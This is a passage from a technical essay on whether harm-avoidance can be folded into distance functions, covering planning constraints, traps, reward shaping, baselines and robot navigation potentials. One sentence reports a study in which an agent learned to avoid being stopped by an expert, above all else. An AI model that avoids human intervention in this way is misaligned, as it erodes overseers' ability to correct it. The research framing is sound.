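A dont-disturb condition overrides the goal, so the agent refuses an order it can't carry out without breaking the condition. A restore condition has lower priority than the goal. For example, an agent that has to uncompress a file to search it should compress it again afterwards, but it should still do the search if it can't recompress the file.

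Both definitions measure change from the starting state, so the agent needn't repair damage that was already there. This also means that dont-disturb conditions can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it works out when the action's effects would break a dont-disturb condition. Suppose the condition is that every file must either exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a paper. It has four ways to respond:

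- *disavow*: let the action through if the effect was already true at the start, which doesn't apply because the paper exists;
- *confront*: prevent the circumstances in which the action has the harmful effect, which is impossible because deletion always removes the file;
- *evade*: make the effect harmless, by copying the paper to tape first;
- *refuse*: look for another way to free up space.

Weld and Etzioni considered a utility function instead but rejected it because the agent would have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Their agent can stop at the first plan that meets its conditions, but their language can express less than a utility function can. They also assume that the agent has complete and correct information, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect.

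In the three-route example, dont-disturb(the vase is intact) correctly rules out the 8-step path. But the language can't express the 5% risk on the ledge, so the planner has to treat the ledge as either safe or fatal. A restore condition on the vase might achieve nothing, because the planner first finds a way to reach the door without considering tidiness, and only then tries to clean up. If it has chosen the path past the vase, it can't mend the vase and gives up on that condition, although the detour would have satisfied it. Weld and Etzioni admit this flaw, but they didn't encounter it in the cases they investigated, because most actions on computers and in kitchens are easy to reverse.

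A distance function can account for a don't-disturb condition if the designers delete every action that breaks the condition and measure the distance to the goal using only the actions that remain. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*. An avoid condition is a statement that must be false throughout the plan, such as "the vase is broken". One way to enforce it is to add "the vase is not broken" to the requirements of every action and of the goal. This allows exactly the same plans as a separate condition does, but it made the planner much worse at finding them.

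| How the planner handled the condition | Solved, of 573 solvable tasks | Proved unsolvable, of 290 unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Added it to every action and the goal | 43 | 37 |
| Best of three ways of building it into the task | 152 | 65 |
| Kept it separate and discarded states that met it | 271 | 83 |
| Also predicted which states lead to it (best version) | 279 | 139 |

The planner had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each task, and the middle column covers runs that accepted any valid plan. Much of the gap comes from how the software adds the condition to actions. For every action, it has to convert the condition into a different logical form, which can be exponentially longer. The figures are good evidence that the form of a condition affects how quickly a planner can use it, but they don't show that the separate form contains more information.

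The last row of the table covers states that are not forbidden but lead inevitably to forbidden ones. Suppose a one-way door opens onto a passage, and the only way out of the passage breaks the vase. A robot in the passage hasn't broken anything yet, but it can no longer reach its goal without breaking the vase. Steinmetz and colleagues call a set of states like this a trap. Any goal state in the set must be forbidden, and every way out of the set must start or end in a forbidden state.

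The planner learns traps as it searches, starting with the avoid condition as the only known trap. When it finds a group of states whose every exit leads into a known trap, that group is a new trap, and the planner looks for a short description of it. For each state, it starts with one fact that conflicts with the goal, such as "the robot is in the passage", and adds further facts only where the description would otherwise include states from which escape is possible. If the lights don't affect whether the robot is trapped, the description leaves them out, so it also covers states that the planner has never visited. Another method starts with every combination of, say, two facts and deletes those that can't belong to a trap. The best version in the table runs this second method first, and the learner starts from its result.

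On the unsolvable tasks, this combination visited about 216 times fewer states, on a geometric average, than the planner that only discarded forbidden states. On the solvable tasks, it visited only about 2.2 times fewer. Steinmetz and colleagues built some of the tests to make the condition matter. They repeatedly found a plan on a road map and forbade some combination of the roads it used, until no plan remained. In three of the ten kinds of solvable task, the condition doomed only the states that already met it, so there was nothing to predict.

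A defender of distance could reasonably cite the trap learner as support. It gives each state a score of 0 or infinity, and infinity means that the agent can't reach the goal by any permitted route. The score is the goal distance reduced to whether it is finite or infinite. The planner works out these scores by itself, as the strong thesis would predict, but it can't work out that breaking the vase is forbidden, so somebody has to specify that.

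### Reading and changing the list

Another, more practical argument for a separate list is that people can read, check and change it without changing the goal. Weld and Etzioni make a related point against agents that rely on carefully engineered reactions instead of an explicit theory of harm. Designers would have to engineer those reactions for every goal the agent might have, and again for every user with a different notion of harm.

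Suppose the owner of a building buys a rug and wants the robot to keep off it. The owner could add this to a list of penalties in one line. A distance function for a building with 2,000 states has 4 million numbers, one for each pair of states, and the new rug could change a large share of them. The owner also couldn't easily check the change, because they couldn't tell from a distance of 14 steps between the kitchen and the door whether the robot is going round a rug or a sofa.

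If the designers have a model of the building, they can mark the rug as closed and have a computer recalculate those numbers. This works well, but it keeps the list and moves it into the model, where the owner can still read and change it. It works less well when the agent has learned its distance function from experience, because the information is then spread across the weights of a neural network. The designers would have to retrain the network or add a separate check on the agent's actions. Two kinds of method handle danger separately in this way. Constrained decision processes limit harm separately from reward, and latent safety filters override actions that a learned model predicts will lead to failure.

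A short list of hazards can still be hard to check. The entry about the rug works only if the robot can recognize a rug. The owner also can't tell from the list which hazards are missing. An owner who reads "don't break the vase" won't learn that the robot must also stay out of the passage behind the one-way door.

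## The case that distances and penalties are interchangeable

On a third view, the dispute is only about notation. One robot might go around a vase because breaking it carries a penalty, and another because the path past the vase counts as longer. If both choices are based on the same numbers, the robots differ only in how their designers wrote those numbers down.

### Turning a penalty into distance

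The conversion takes one line. Let c(s, a) be the ordinary cost of an action and p(s, a) a penalty that is zero for harmless actions and positive for dangerous ones. Add them to get a new cost,

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + p(s, a),

and let the new distance between two states be the least total of c′ on the way from one to the other. The earlier proof of the triangle inequality needed only that an agent can follow one plan and then another, so it still works, and the new distance is a quasimetric. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2014) builds a quasimetric in this way from any positive cost of actions, and Wang and colleagues prove their theorem for any step costs that are zero or more.

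In the three-route example, the path past the vase now has length 8 + p. With p = 3, its length is 11 and the robot still breaks the vase. With p = 5, its length is 13, so the robot takes the 12-step detour, the shortest safe route. Any p above 4 has this effect, and the route-finding program needs no separate rule about vases. An infinite p prohibits breaking the vase. Some robot planners similarly assign low speeds to places near obstacles, though a limit on the *probability* of harm is harder to convert into a distance.

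The added cost can't be negative. Suppose each step costs 1, and the designers give the robot a bonus of 3 for each visit to a charging point that it can leave and re-enter in 2 steps. Each loop lowers the total cost by 1, and the robot can repeat the loop forever, so there is no minimum cost.

The penalty also has to be the same whatever the goal. Suppose breaking the vase carries no penalty when the owner wants it smashed, but a penalty of 50 when the owner wants the robot at the door. If the vase stands on the fourth step of an eight-step path, the distance from the start to "just past the broken vase" is 4, and the distance from there to "at the door, vase broken" is also 4. But the distance from the start to "at the door, vase broken" is 58, the 8 steps plus the penalty of 50, which violates the triangle inequality. Weld and Etzioni's restore condition makes this kind of exception, because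 it lapses when the goal itself requires the change. Designers who want such exceptions need either a separate distance for each goal or a model that records what the owner asked for.

### Reading the penalty back out

If distances and penalties are really the same information, the conversion should also work in reverse. Suppose somebody has the exact distance to the door and a model of the building, but not the costs. Rearranging the equation for the distance gives

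c(s, a) ≥ d(s, g) − the sum, over all s′, of T(s, a, s′) · d(s′, g),

with equality when a is a best action. The distance therefore fixes the cost of every action that an ideal agent would take. For any other action it gives only a minimum.

If each step counts as 1 and breaking the vase adds a penalty of 50, a robot just before the vase can go straight on to the door for a total of 55, or walk back 3 steps and take the detour for a total of 15. Its distance to the door is therefore 15. Just past the vase, the distance is 4. The difference is 11, so the step that breaks the vase must count for at least 11, which makes the penalty at least 10. A penalty of 500 would give the same distances. With a penalty of 5, the robot would do better to go straight on, and the difference would be 6, which gives the penalty exactly once the ordinary step is subtracted.

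The lost information matters only when the building changes. If builders replace the detour with a 40-step one, the robot should go past the vase when that route totals 18 (with a penalty of 10) and take the detour when it totals 58 (with a penalty of 50). The old distances to the door aren't enough to determine which route is right.

The designers could avoid this problem by storing a cost-to-go for every action as well as every state. They could then subtract the average remaining distance to recover each finite cost exactly. Distances between all pairs of states would also be enough here, since the distance from "just before the vase" to "just past the broken vase" is 51 and the robot has no other way to get there. But someone would still have to know that an ordinary step costs 1, because otherwise the 51 could reflect a very muddy floor instead of a broken vase.

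*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for systems without randomness. The agent receives a penalty for entering a set of failure states, and a state is called viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever from there. If every non-viable state leads to failure within some fixed time, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure from every viable state. Those controllers are also optimal under an outright ban on failure, and raising the penalty further doesn't change this.

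Above that threshold, the values of viable states no longer depend on the penalty, so its size can't be recovered from them. An exact value function can still be used to locate the danger, because a large enough penalty gives every doomed state a lower value than every viable one, and a single cut-off then separates the two groups.

The threshold can be very high for an agent that discounts heavily. With γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives 50 steps after the fatal mistake is discounted to about 0.5% of its size, so it must be roughly 190 times as large as a penalty for immediate failure to have the same effect.

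### Where to put zero

In the same forum exchange, Ngo remarked that the difference between positive and negative motivation depends on where one sets zero. A commenter responded with a related argument that an agent could move towards everything it tries and still learn to avoid things. It would move more strongly towards the better options, and since its probabilities have to add up to 1, the worse options would become less likely.

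The argument concerns policy gradient methods, in which an agent tries actions at random and adjusts their probabilities according to the reward R. If π(a) is the probability of action a, each trial produces the adjustment R · ∇log π(a), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the agent's adjustable parameters. Adding a constant k to every reward changes the average adjustment by

k · (the sum, over all a, of π(a) · ∇log π(a)) = k · ∇(the sum of all π(a)) = k · ∇1 = 0.

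For example, if a robot chooses between the detour and the path past the vase with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the detour, then ∇log π is +0.5 for the detour and −0.5 for the other path. A positive adjustment to the parameter makes the detour more likely.

| Reward for detour, vase path | Adjustment after detour | Adjustment after vase path | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
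| +1, −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| +3, +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| +11, +9 | +5.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 | 25 |

In the second and third rows the robot gets only positive rewards, and each trial makes whatever it just did more likely. On average it still learns to take the detour. But in the third row it would have to average about 100 trials before the typical error shrank to the size of the signal.

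The commenter showed that the variance grows with the square of k when k is large, but overlooked in the proof that a small shift away from the average reward can sometimes reduce the variance. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best constant to subtract approaches the long-run average reward as the bias of the gradient estimate approaches zero. Subtracting an average reward is standard practice in training language models. One method in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) scores each answer against the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

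The commenter also suggested that people have a partly built-in baseline of this kind, set by what was normal for their ancestors. Pleasure and pain would then feel like opposites because that baseline makes learning faster, even though the mathematics doesn't require separating them.

Another participant objected that results like this hardly apply to agents that see only a tiny part of their world. The proof assumes the agent will eventually try everything, but a real agent has to guess about most things from a few examples. A robot that gets +1 for walking past the vase might become more willing to use narrow passages in general, including a ledge it has never tried, while one that gets −1 might become less willing. The commenter more or less accepted this and agreed that in practice the zero point might have to be very close to the best one.

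*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that the constant matters to agents that learn values with neural networks. Raising all rewards made the agents stick to what they knew, and lowering all rewards made them explore. An untrained network's value estimates often start close to zero. If every reward is negative, the actions the agent has tried soon have lower estimates than those it hasn't, so it tries something new. The constant could therefore determine whether a robot near a pit stays on the path or explores over the edge.

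### When an episode can end early

The constant leaves even an ideal optimiser's choice of plan unchanged only if it applies for the same length of time under every plan. If the agent acts forever, an extra k per step adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every plan. Plans that end sooner receive less of it.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a world with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. It should keep going as long as possible if every reward is +1 but leave at once if every reward is −1, even though the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant.

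Ending the episode when the robot falls into the pit can stop a distance from deterring the robot from danger. Suppose the fall happens on the third step of the ledge. With a cost of 1 per step, crossing the ledge then has an expected cost of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 3 = 5.85, which is lower than that of any other route. The pit was infinitely far from the door only because the robot kept incurring a cost for each step it spent there. If the robot could jump in deliberately on its first step, its expected cost would be even lower.

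*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both kinds of error in agents that learned from demonstrations. Agents with only positive rewards always continued until the time limit and never learned the task. Agents with only negative rewards did better when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, these agents had shorter episodes and succeeded less often.

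Ending an episode early can also act as an implicit penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could end an episode by stopping the agent. The researchers set the added reward for being stopped to zero, yet the agent still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed.

### A distance used as a hint

Designers often add a distance to the reward to speed up learning, but the mathematics of this practice is evidence against the strong thesis. A simple bonus for progress can go badly wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20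 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Their theorem is that this never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added reward might change them, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. (Rescaling all the rewards by a positive factor is harmless too.)

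To see why it works, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it changes every plan's total equally and the best plan stays the best. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a later addition to the theorem, under which designers usually set Φ to zero in every final state.

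This also explains the trouble with constant rewards. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward c per step is the same as a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. If the final states also have that potential, the theorem's guarantee fails.

Now suppose the robot's reward is −1 per step, with no penalty for breaking the vase, but its designers have an excellent distance d that includes a vase penalty of 50. They use it as a hint by setting Φ(s) = −d(s, g), without discounting. The distance is 12 at the start and 0 at the door, so the hint adds 12 to both routes. The path past the vase scores −8 + 12 = 4 and the detour scores −12 + 12 = 0. The robot breaks the vase, as it would have without the hint.

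On the path past the vase, the distance rises from 12 to 15 over the first three steps, so the robot loses 1 point on each. When it then breaks the vase, the distance falls from 15 to 4 and the robot gains 11 points. The hint discourages approaching the vase but rewards breaking it, because the breakage is then no longer ahead of the robot.

A distance added only as a potential-based hint therefore can't make an optimal agent avoid anything that its reward ignores. To make the robot take the detour, the designers have to put the 50 into the step costs that define its objective. The theorem also protects against bad hints, because the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this protection, since its hints come from a model that interprets images.

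A shaping hint does change how an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several common algorithms, the hint has the same effect as starting with different guesses for the Q-values. A better starting guess usually speeds up learning but doesn't necessarily make it safer.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, using a 9 × 9 grid with a line of lava that had one gap. Their agent could see only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of cells. It got a reward for reaching the goal, and touching lava ended the episode with a reward of 0. In the table, deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps, and success is the average success rate over all of training.

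| Hint | Deaths, 7 × 7 view | Deaths, 5 × 5 view | Success, 7 × 7 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% | 0.56 |
| Straight-line distance | 53.3% | 58.2% | 0.45 |
| Straight-line distance, with lower potential beside lava | 56.3% | – | 0.47 |
| Shortest path around the lava | 28.9% | 43.0% | 0.84 |

The shortest-path hint helped the agent find the gap, so it learned much faster, but it died more often early on. The cause is probably the rule that sets the potential to 0 in final states, which include the lava as well as the goal. The potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal, so halfway along, with the straight-line hint, stepping into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the hint adds the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, but an agent that has just started learning responds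 to the immediate bonus. The experiment had ten runs per condition, and the comparison of deaths was exploratory, although the researchers had derived the direction of the effect beforehand.

### A planner that looks only a few steps ahead

The distance has much more influence if the agent stops planning before it reaches the goal. Chess programs, for example, search some number of moves ahead and then score the final positions. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, show that such scores are equivalent to potential-based hints. After H steps, the hint has added γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The second term is the same for every plan, but the first is a score for the state where the search stopped, and nothing cancels it.

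Suppose the robot has the same reward and distance as before, and it chooses the plan with the lowest total of steps taken plus distance remaining. If it looks 3 steps ahead, the path past the vase scores 3 + 15 = 18 and the detour scores 3 + 9 = 12. It takes the detour, although its reward has no term for vases.

If the robot looks 4 steps ahead, it breaks the vase. Its plan ends on the far side of the vase, where the remaining distance is 4, so that path scores 4 + 4 = 8, while the detour still scores 12. The remaining distance leaves out the 50 for breaking the vase because the planner has already simulated that step and counted it as 1, so searching further has made the robot less careful. If the planner also added the vase penalty to the step that breaks the vase, the path would score 4 + 50 + 4 = 58, and the robot would take the detour however far it looked ahead.

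Sorg and colleagues also prove that step rewards can express preferences that scores for final states can't. Suppose two plans of equal length start and finish in the same states, but one crosses a wet floor. Both get the same score for their final state, but a penalty on the wet step lowers the total for the plan that includes it. A planner that considers every outcome up to its horizon needs only the exact value of the final states. Planners that sample only some outcomes also make errors earlier in the search, and step rewards can correct some of these.

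### Where the numbers come from

An ideal optimiser behaves the same whether its designers call the 50 a penalty or extra distance, as long as they put it in the objective. Either way, the owner still has to say what the vase is worth, and the model still has to include the pit.

Agents can also get information about danger from something nobody considered part of the objective. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that learned from a fixed set of recordings to reach a key in a grid with lava, and that behaved well even when trained with the wrong rewards. Recordings in which the agent touched lava stopped early, and the longest ones tended to end at the key. The learning method was pessimistic about anything the recordings didn't cover, so it favoured behaviour that kept the agent going. An engineer who checked only the reward function would have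 missed the information about lava, because it was in the lengths of the recordings.

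## What robot navigation shows about putting goal and obstacles in one function

Since the 1980s, robot engineers have tried to build a single function that leads a robot to its goal and keeps it away from obstacles. Their attempts test the conversion from penalties to distance in practice, because a robot that follows a bad function visibly stops or hits something. The results depend heavily on where the designers put the penalty. Adding it to a score for each position can create traps where the robot stops short of its goal, but adding it to the distance counted for moving through that position does not.

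### A pull and a push

Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, treated the goal as a pole that attracts a robot and obstacles as surfaces that repel it. Engineers had usually left collision avoidance to a slow planning program. Khatib moved it into the fast controller, which updated its commands 225 times a second. The method gives each position x a height, called an artificial potential, and the robot moves downhill. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, write the two parts of the height as

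U_pull(x) = ½ · K_pull · (straight-line distance from x to the goal)²

U_push(x) = ½ · K_push · (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ ≤ ρ₀, and 0 otherwise.

Here ρ is the distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the range of the push, and the two Ks set the strengths of the pull and the push. The slope of the first part gives a pull of K_pull times the distance to the goal. The slope of the second gives a push of K_push · (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ², which grows without limit as the robot nears the obstacle's surface. With several obstacles, the robot adds up their pushes.

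Suppose the robot has entered a U-shaped wall through its open end, and the door is 3.5 m beyond the middle of the back wall. Suppose also that both strengths are 1 and ρ₀ is 1 m. Half a metre from the back wall, the door is 4 m away, so the pull is 4. The push is (1/0.5 − 1)/0.5², which is also 4, in the opposite direction, so the robot stops. If it drifts sideways, the pull brings it back to the middle, and if it backs away, the push weakens and the pull moves it forward again. The robot is at a *local minimum*, a point other than the goal where the function is lower than at all the points around it.

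The walking distance has no such trap. If the U is 4 m wide and its arms are 3 m long, the robot must walk about 10.2 m, past the end of an arm and round to the door. Backing up by a metre shortens the walk to 9.5 m but lengthens the straight line from 4 m to 5 m. Khatib's pull depends on the straight line, and the push depends only on how near the wall is, so neither depends on the length of the way round.

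The push can also keep the robot from a goal it could easily reach. With the same settings, a robot heading for a charger half a metre from a wall would stop about 32 cm short of the charger.

Khatib acknowledged that local minima could trap a robot before it reached its goal in a cluttered space, and suggested that a planner supply intermediate goals. Tuning the push from obstacles doesn't reliably solve the problem. In an example from Singletary and colleagues, a simulated robot had to pass two obstacles. It reached its goal when the push had a range of 1 m or 0.25 m, but got stuck at 0.5 m and oscillated at 0.1 m.

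Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, tested a similar method on CARMEL, a 125 kg robot that could travel at 0.8 m per second. They typed the obstacles into its map and switched off its distance sensors, so that noisy readings couldn't explain the results. They listed four limits:

- the robot stalls in traps such as the U;
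- it may not pass between two obstacles that stand close together, because their combined push points away from the gap;
- it can start to swing from side to side when it travels beside an obstacle;
- it swings more severely in narrow corridors, where both walls push.

In one run, a change in the width of a narrow corridor made the robot swing from side to side until it crashed. The condition for stable travel gets harder to meet as speed and delay increase. For the version the researchers used, a robot going eight times as fast would need a corridor twice as wide. They abandoned potential fields altogether.

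The swings come partly from the delay between measuring a push and turning the wheels, so they could affect other functions with steep slopes too. The failure at the gap is more relevant to the strong thesis. The robot may need to stay well away from each doorpost, but the doorway between them is still open. A finite penalty for going through would make the doorway count as a longer route without closing it.

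### One function without false minima

Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, studied potentials without traps, which they called navigation functions. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) gives two defining properties. First, the function's only minimum is at the goal, and any other flat point is a *saddle*, which is lowest along one line and highest along another, like a mountain pass. Second, the function has the same maximum value on every wall and obstacle surface, so a robot that starts in free space and always moves downhill can't reach those surfaces.

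Koditschek and Rimon found a formula for a "sphere world", which in the plane is a round room containing round obstacles that don't touch:

φ(x) = D(x) / (D(x)ᵏ + β(x))^(1/k).

D(x) is the squared straight-line distance to the goal. β(x) is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. An obstacle's factor is the squared distance from x to its centre minus its squared radius, so it is zero on the surface and positive outside it. The whole function is therefore 0 at the goal, 1 on every surface, and between 0 and 1 everywhere else.

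The exponent k determines how much the goal counts relative to the obstacles, because φ rises and falls with k · log D − log β. At any flat point, the slope due to the goal must balance the slope due to the obstacles. If k is small, this can happen in the open space between obstacles, where β can create a hollow. Raising k steepens the goal's slope, so the two can balance only where the obstacles' slope is also very steep, right beside a surface. A flat point 4 m from the goal is roughly 4/(2k) metres from the surface, or 20 cm with k = 10 and 2 cm with k = 100.

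Behind a round obstacle, on the side away from the goal, there is a point where the goal's pull and the obstacle's push cancel. This point is a saddle and can't hold the robot in place, because a step to either side at the same distance from the obstacle brings the robot closer to the goal. Behind a flat wall, a sideways step takes the robot further from the goal, so it gets trapped where the pull and push cancel.

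The general rule is that the obstacle's far side must curve more tightly than a circle drawn around the goal through the same point. Round obstacles always satisfy this rule. *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (2016) proves that a large enough k works for them whatever their size and placement, as long as they don't overlap. A gently bowed wall with a radius of 10 m and its far face 4 m from the goal violates the rule. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) finds that a local minimum can appear behind an ellipsoid when its shape and position don't meet the necessary condition.

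For more complicated shapes, engineers can smoothly deform the real map into a sphere world, use the formula there, and convert the result back to the real map. This can turn the U into a disc. But *Conformal Navigation Transformations with Application to Robot Navigation in Complex Workspaces* (2022) notes that nobody had an efficient way to construct the deformation in the general case.

### Why some saddles must remain

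No choice of k removes the saddles. A loop of rope around a pillar shows why. If every point of the rope slid downhill to the goal, the loop would shrink to a single spot, which it can't do without passing through the pillar. So at least one point must get stuck on the way down.

Topology gives the exact count. For a smooth function on a plane room with M obstacles, highest on every boundary and with no degenerate flat points,

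minima − saddles + maxima = 1 − M.

With one minimum and no interior maxima, there are exactly M saddles, one for each obstacle. Each interior maximum would add another saddle. The saddles do little practical harm. Filippidis and Kyriakopoulos explain that a robot gets stuck at one only if it starts from a set of points with zero measure, such as a thin line across a floor, and that the saddles are unstable. A slight nudge sends the robot round one side of the obstacle or the other.

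The exact goal distance has a counterpart to these saddles. Along a line behind a pillar, the left and right routes to the goal are equally long. The distance has a crease there instead of a smooth saddle, and the robot can take either route. The saddle comes from making the function smooth, so it isn't an argument against combining goal and obstacles.

In *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions*, Rimon and Koditschek write that a navigation function encodes "complete information about the freespace and goal". Such functions exist for any robot and obstacle course, so one function can represent both the goal and the obstacles, which answers one of the four points in dispute. But the proof assumes a complete map, and designers have to enter a factor for every obstacle by hand.

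A navigation function also isn't a distance, even though following its slope leads to the goal. If the robot is 4 m from the goal, k is 10 and β is 100, with lengths in metres, φ differs from 1 by less than one part in 100 billion. Its slope still points the right way, but its value is useless for comparing a 6-step route with a 12-step one.

### Stretching space

Designers can keep an actual distance if they slow the robot down near obstacles. Let f(x) be the speed they permit at x, and let u(x) be the shortest travel time from x to the goal. Then u is zero at the goal and elsewhere satisfies the *Eikonal equation*,

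|∇u(x)| = 1/f(x),

where |∇u| is the steepness of u. At half speed, each metre takes twice as long, so travel time rises twice as steeply. Reducing the speed from 1 to f adds 1/f − 1 to the cost of each metre, exactly as a penalty of that size would.

In the three-route example, let each step be a metre and the normal speed be 1 metre per second. If the slow zone covers the whole ledge, crossing it at speed f takes 6/f seconds, so any speed below one half makes it slower than the 12-second detour. The route past the vase takes 8/f seconds, so its speed must be below two thirds to make it slower than the detour. The designers still have to choose two numbers, but these are now speed limits instead of penalties.

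Unlike Khatib's potential, travel time has no false minima. The equation makes the slope nonzero wherever the robot can move at a finite speed, and at a crease, where two routes tie, the robot can follow either one. Inside the U, travel time falls towards the open end. The calculation includes the penalty in every possible route's travel time before picking the fastest route, so the penalty can make a route take longer without creating a false minimum.

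Computing u takes more work than Khatib's method because the value of u at one place can depend on a blocked corridor at the other end of the building. A robot using Khatib's method needs only the direction of the goal and the nearby obstacles.

The basic equation permits the same speed in every direction. Finsler geometry allows the length of a short movement to depend on its position and direction. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) gives changes in altitude and irreversible use of energy as examples of what such distances can model. Suppose that near a pit each metre towards the edge counts as 10 and each metre away counts as 1. For two points 2 m apart on a line towards the edge, the distance is then 20 going towards the edge and 2 going away. An ordinary slow zone with f = 0.1 would make it 20 both ways, even for a robot trying to leave.

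However, penalizing only movement towards the edge wouldn't discourage a robot from walking along it, so the designers would need to penalize that too.

Archer and colleagues add a different quantity to the distance, the information an agent must process to choose its actions. This can make a longer but simpler and safer route count as shorter. A ledge that demands careful steering could therefore become long without anybody labelling it dangerous. This gives the strong thesis some support, but only for dangers that are hard to steer past, because a robot can break a vase while processing very little information.

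### Learned distances and walls

Some recent methods train a neural network to satisfy the Eikonal equation or a close variant. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) builds on the method of Wang and colleagues, which makes the distances between states as large as possible while keeping the length of each recorded step to at most 1. It replaces that limit with a requirement that the distance have a slope of 1 at sampled states, so the network needs only samples of states and goals, not recorded journeys between them.

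Giammarino and Qureshi measured how often simulated robots reached their goals in mazes and how much of the time they were touching walls. Here are some results for recordings of ordinary navigation:

| Maze and robot | Method | Reached the goal | Time touching walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, moving point | Wang and colleagues' method | 89% | 59% |
| Large, moving point | Eikonal version | 90% | 11% |
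| Giant, moving point | Wang and colleagues' method | 69% | 60% |
| Giant, moving point | Eikonal version | 82% | 18% |
| Giant, four-legged robot | Wang and colleagues' method | 0% | 55% |
| Giant, four-legged robot | Eikonal version | 8% | 35% |

In the large maze, the two methods succeeded almost equally often, but with one of them the robot scraped along walls more than half the time. Neither method's objective treats a collision as worse than any other step. Walls matter only because the robot can't go through them, so success rates alone can't show whether a learned distance keeps a robot away from obstacles.

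Giammarino and Qureshi attribute the lower collision rates to more accurate distances. But the Eikonal version in this comparison also had a two-level controller that chose intermediate goals, which may explain some of the difference. Another version learned the Eikonal distance over positions alone. It raised the four-legged robot's success in the giant maze to 59%, though the robot still touched walls 28% of the time.

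Their theory doesn't cover the kind of danger that matters most for the strong thesis. It assumes a speed of 1 in every direction, with no slow zone near obstacles. It also assumes a finite distance to the goal from every permitted state, which excludes the pit.

Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, object that the Eikonal version has no explicit condition at walls. They add one. If ν is the direction pointing straight into the wall, the learned distance d must satisfy

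ν · ∇d ≥ 0,

which means that moving into the wall may not bring the robot closer to its goal. They also estimate from recordings which movements the robot can make over several steps, instead of assuming that it can move equally well in all directions.

In a giant maze with recordings of short journeys, their four-legged robot touched walls 4% of the time, compared with 7% for Giammarino and Qureshi's two-level method and 16% for Wang and colleagues' method. For a simulated humanoid, the figures were 7%, 13% and 27%. The new method also reached more goals in both cases. It changed the model of movement as well, so the wall condition may not explain all of the improvement. The two teams report widely different collision rates for the same method and maze, so their figures are not comparable with each other.

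The wall condition is a separate representation of obstacles, although nobody specified the walls by hand. Yamada and colleagues infer them from the places that the recorded robots visited, after filling small gaps. This works for walls because no recorded robot could enter them. But if the recordings included robots falling into a pit, the pit would look like free space. A safe corridor that no robot had used could also look like solid wall.

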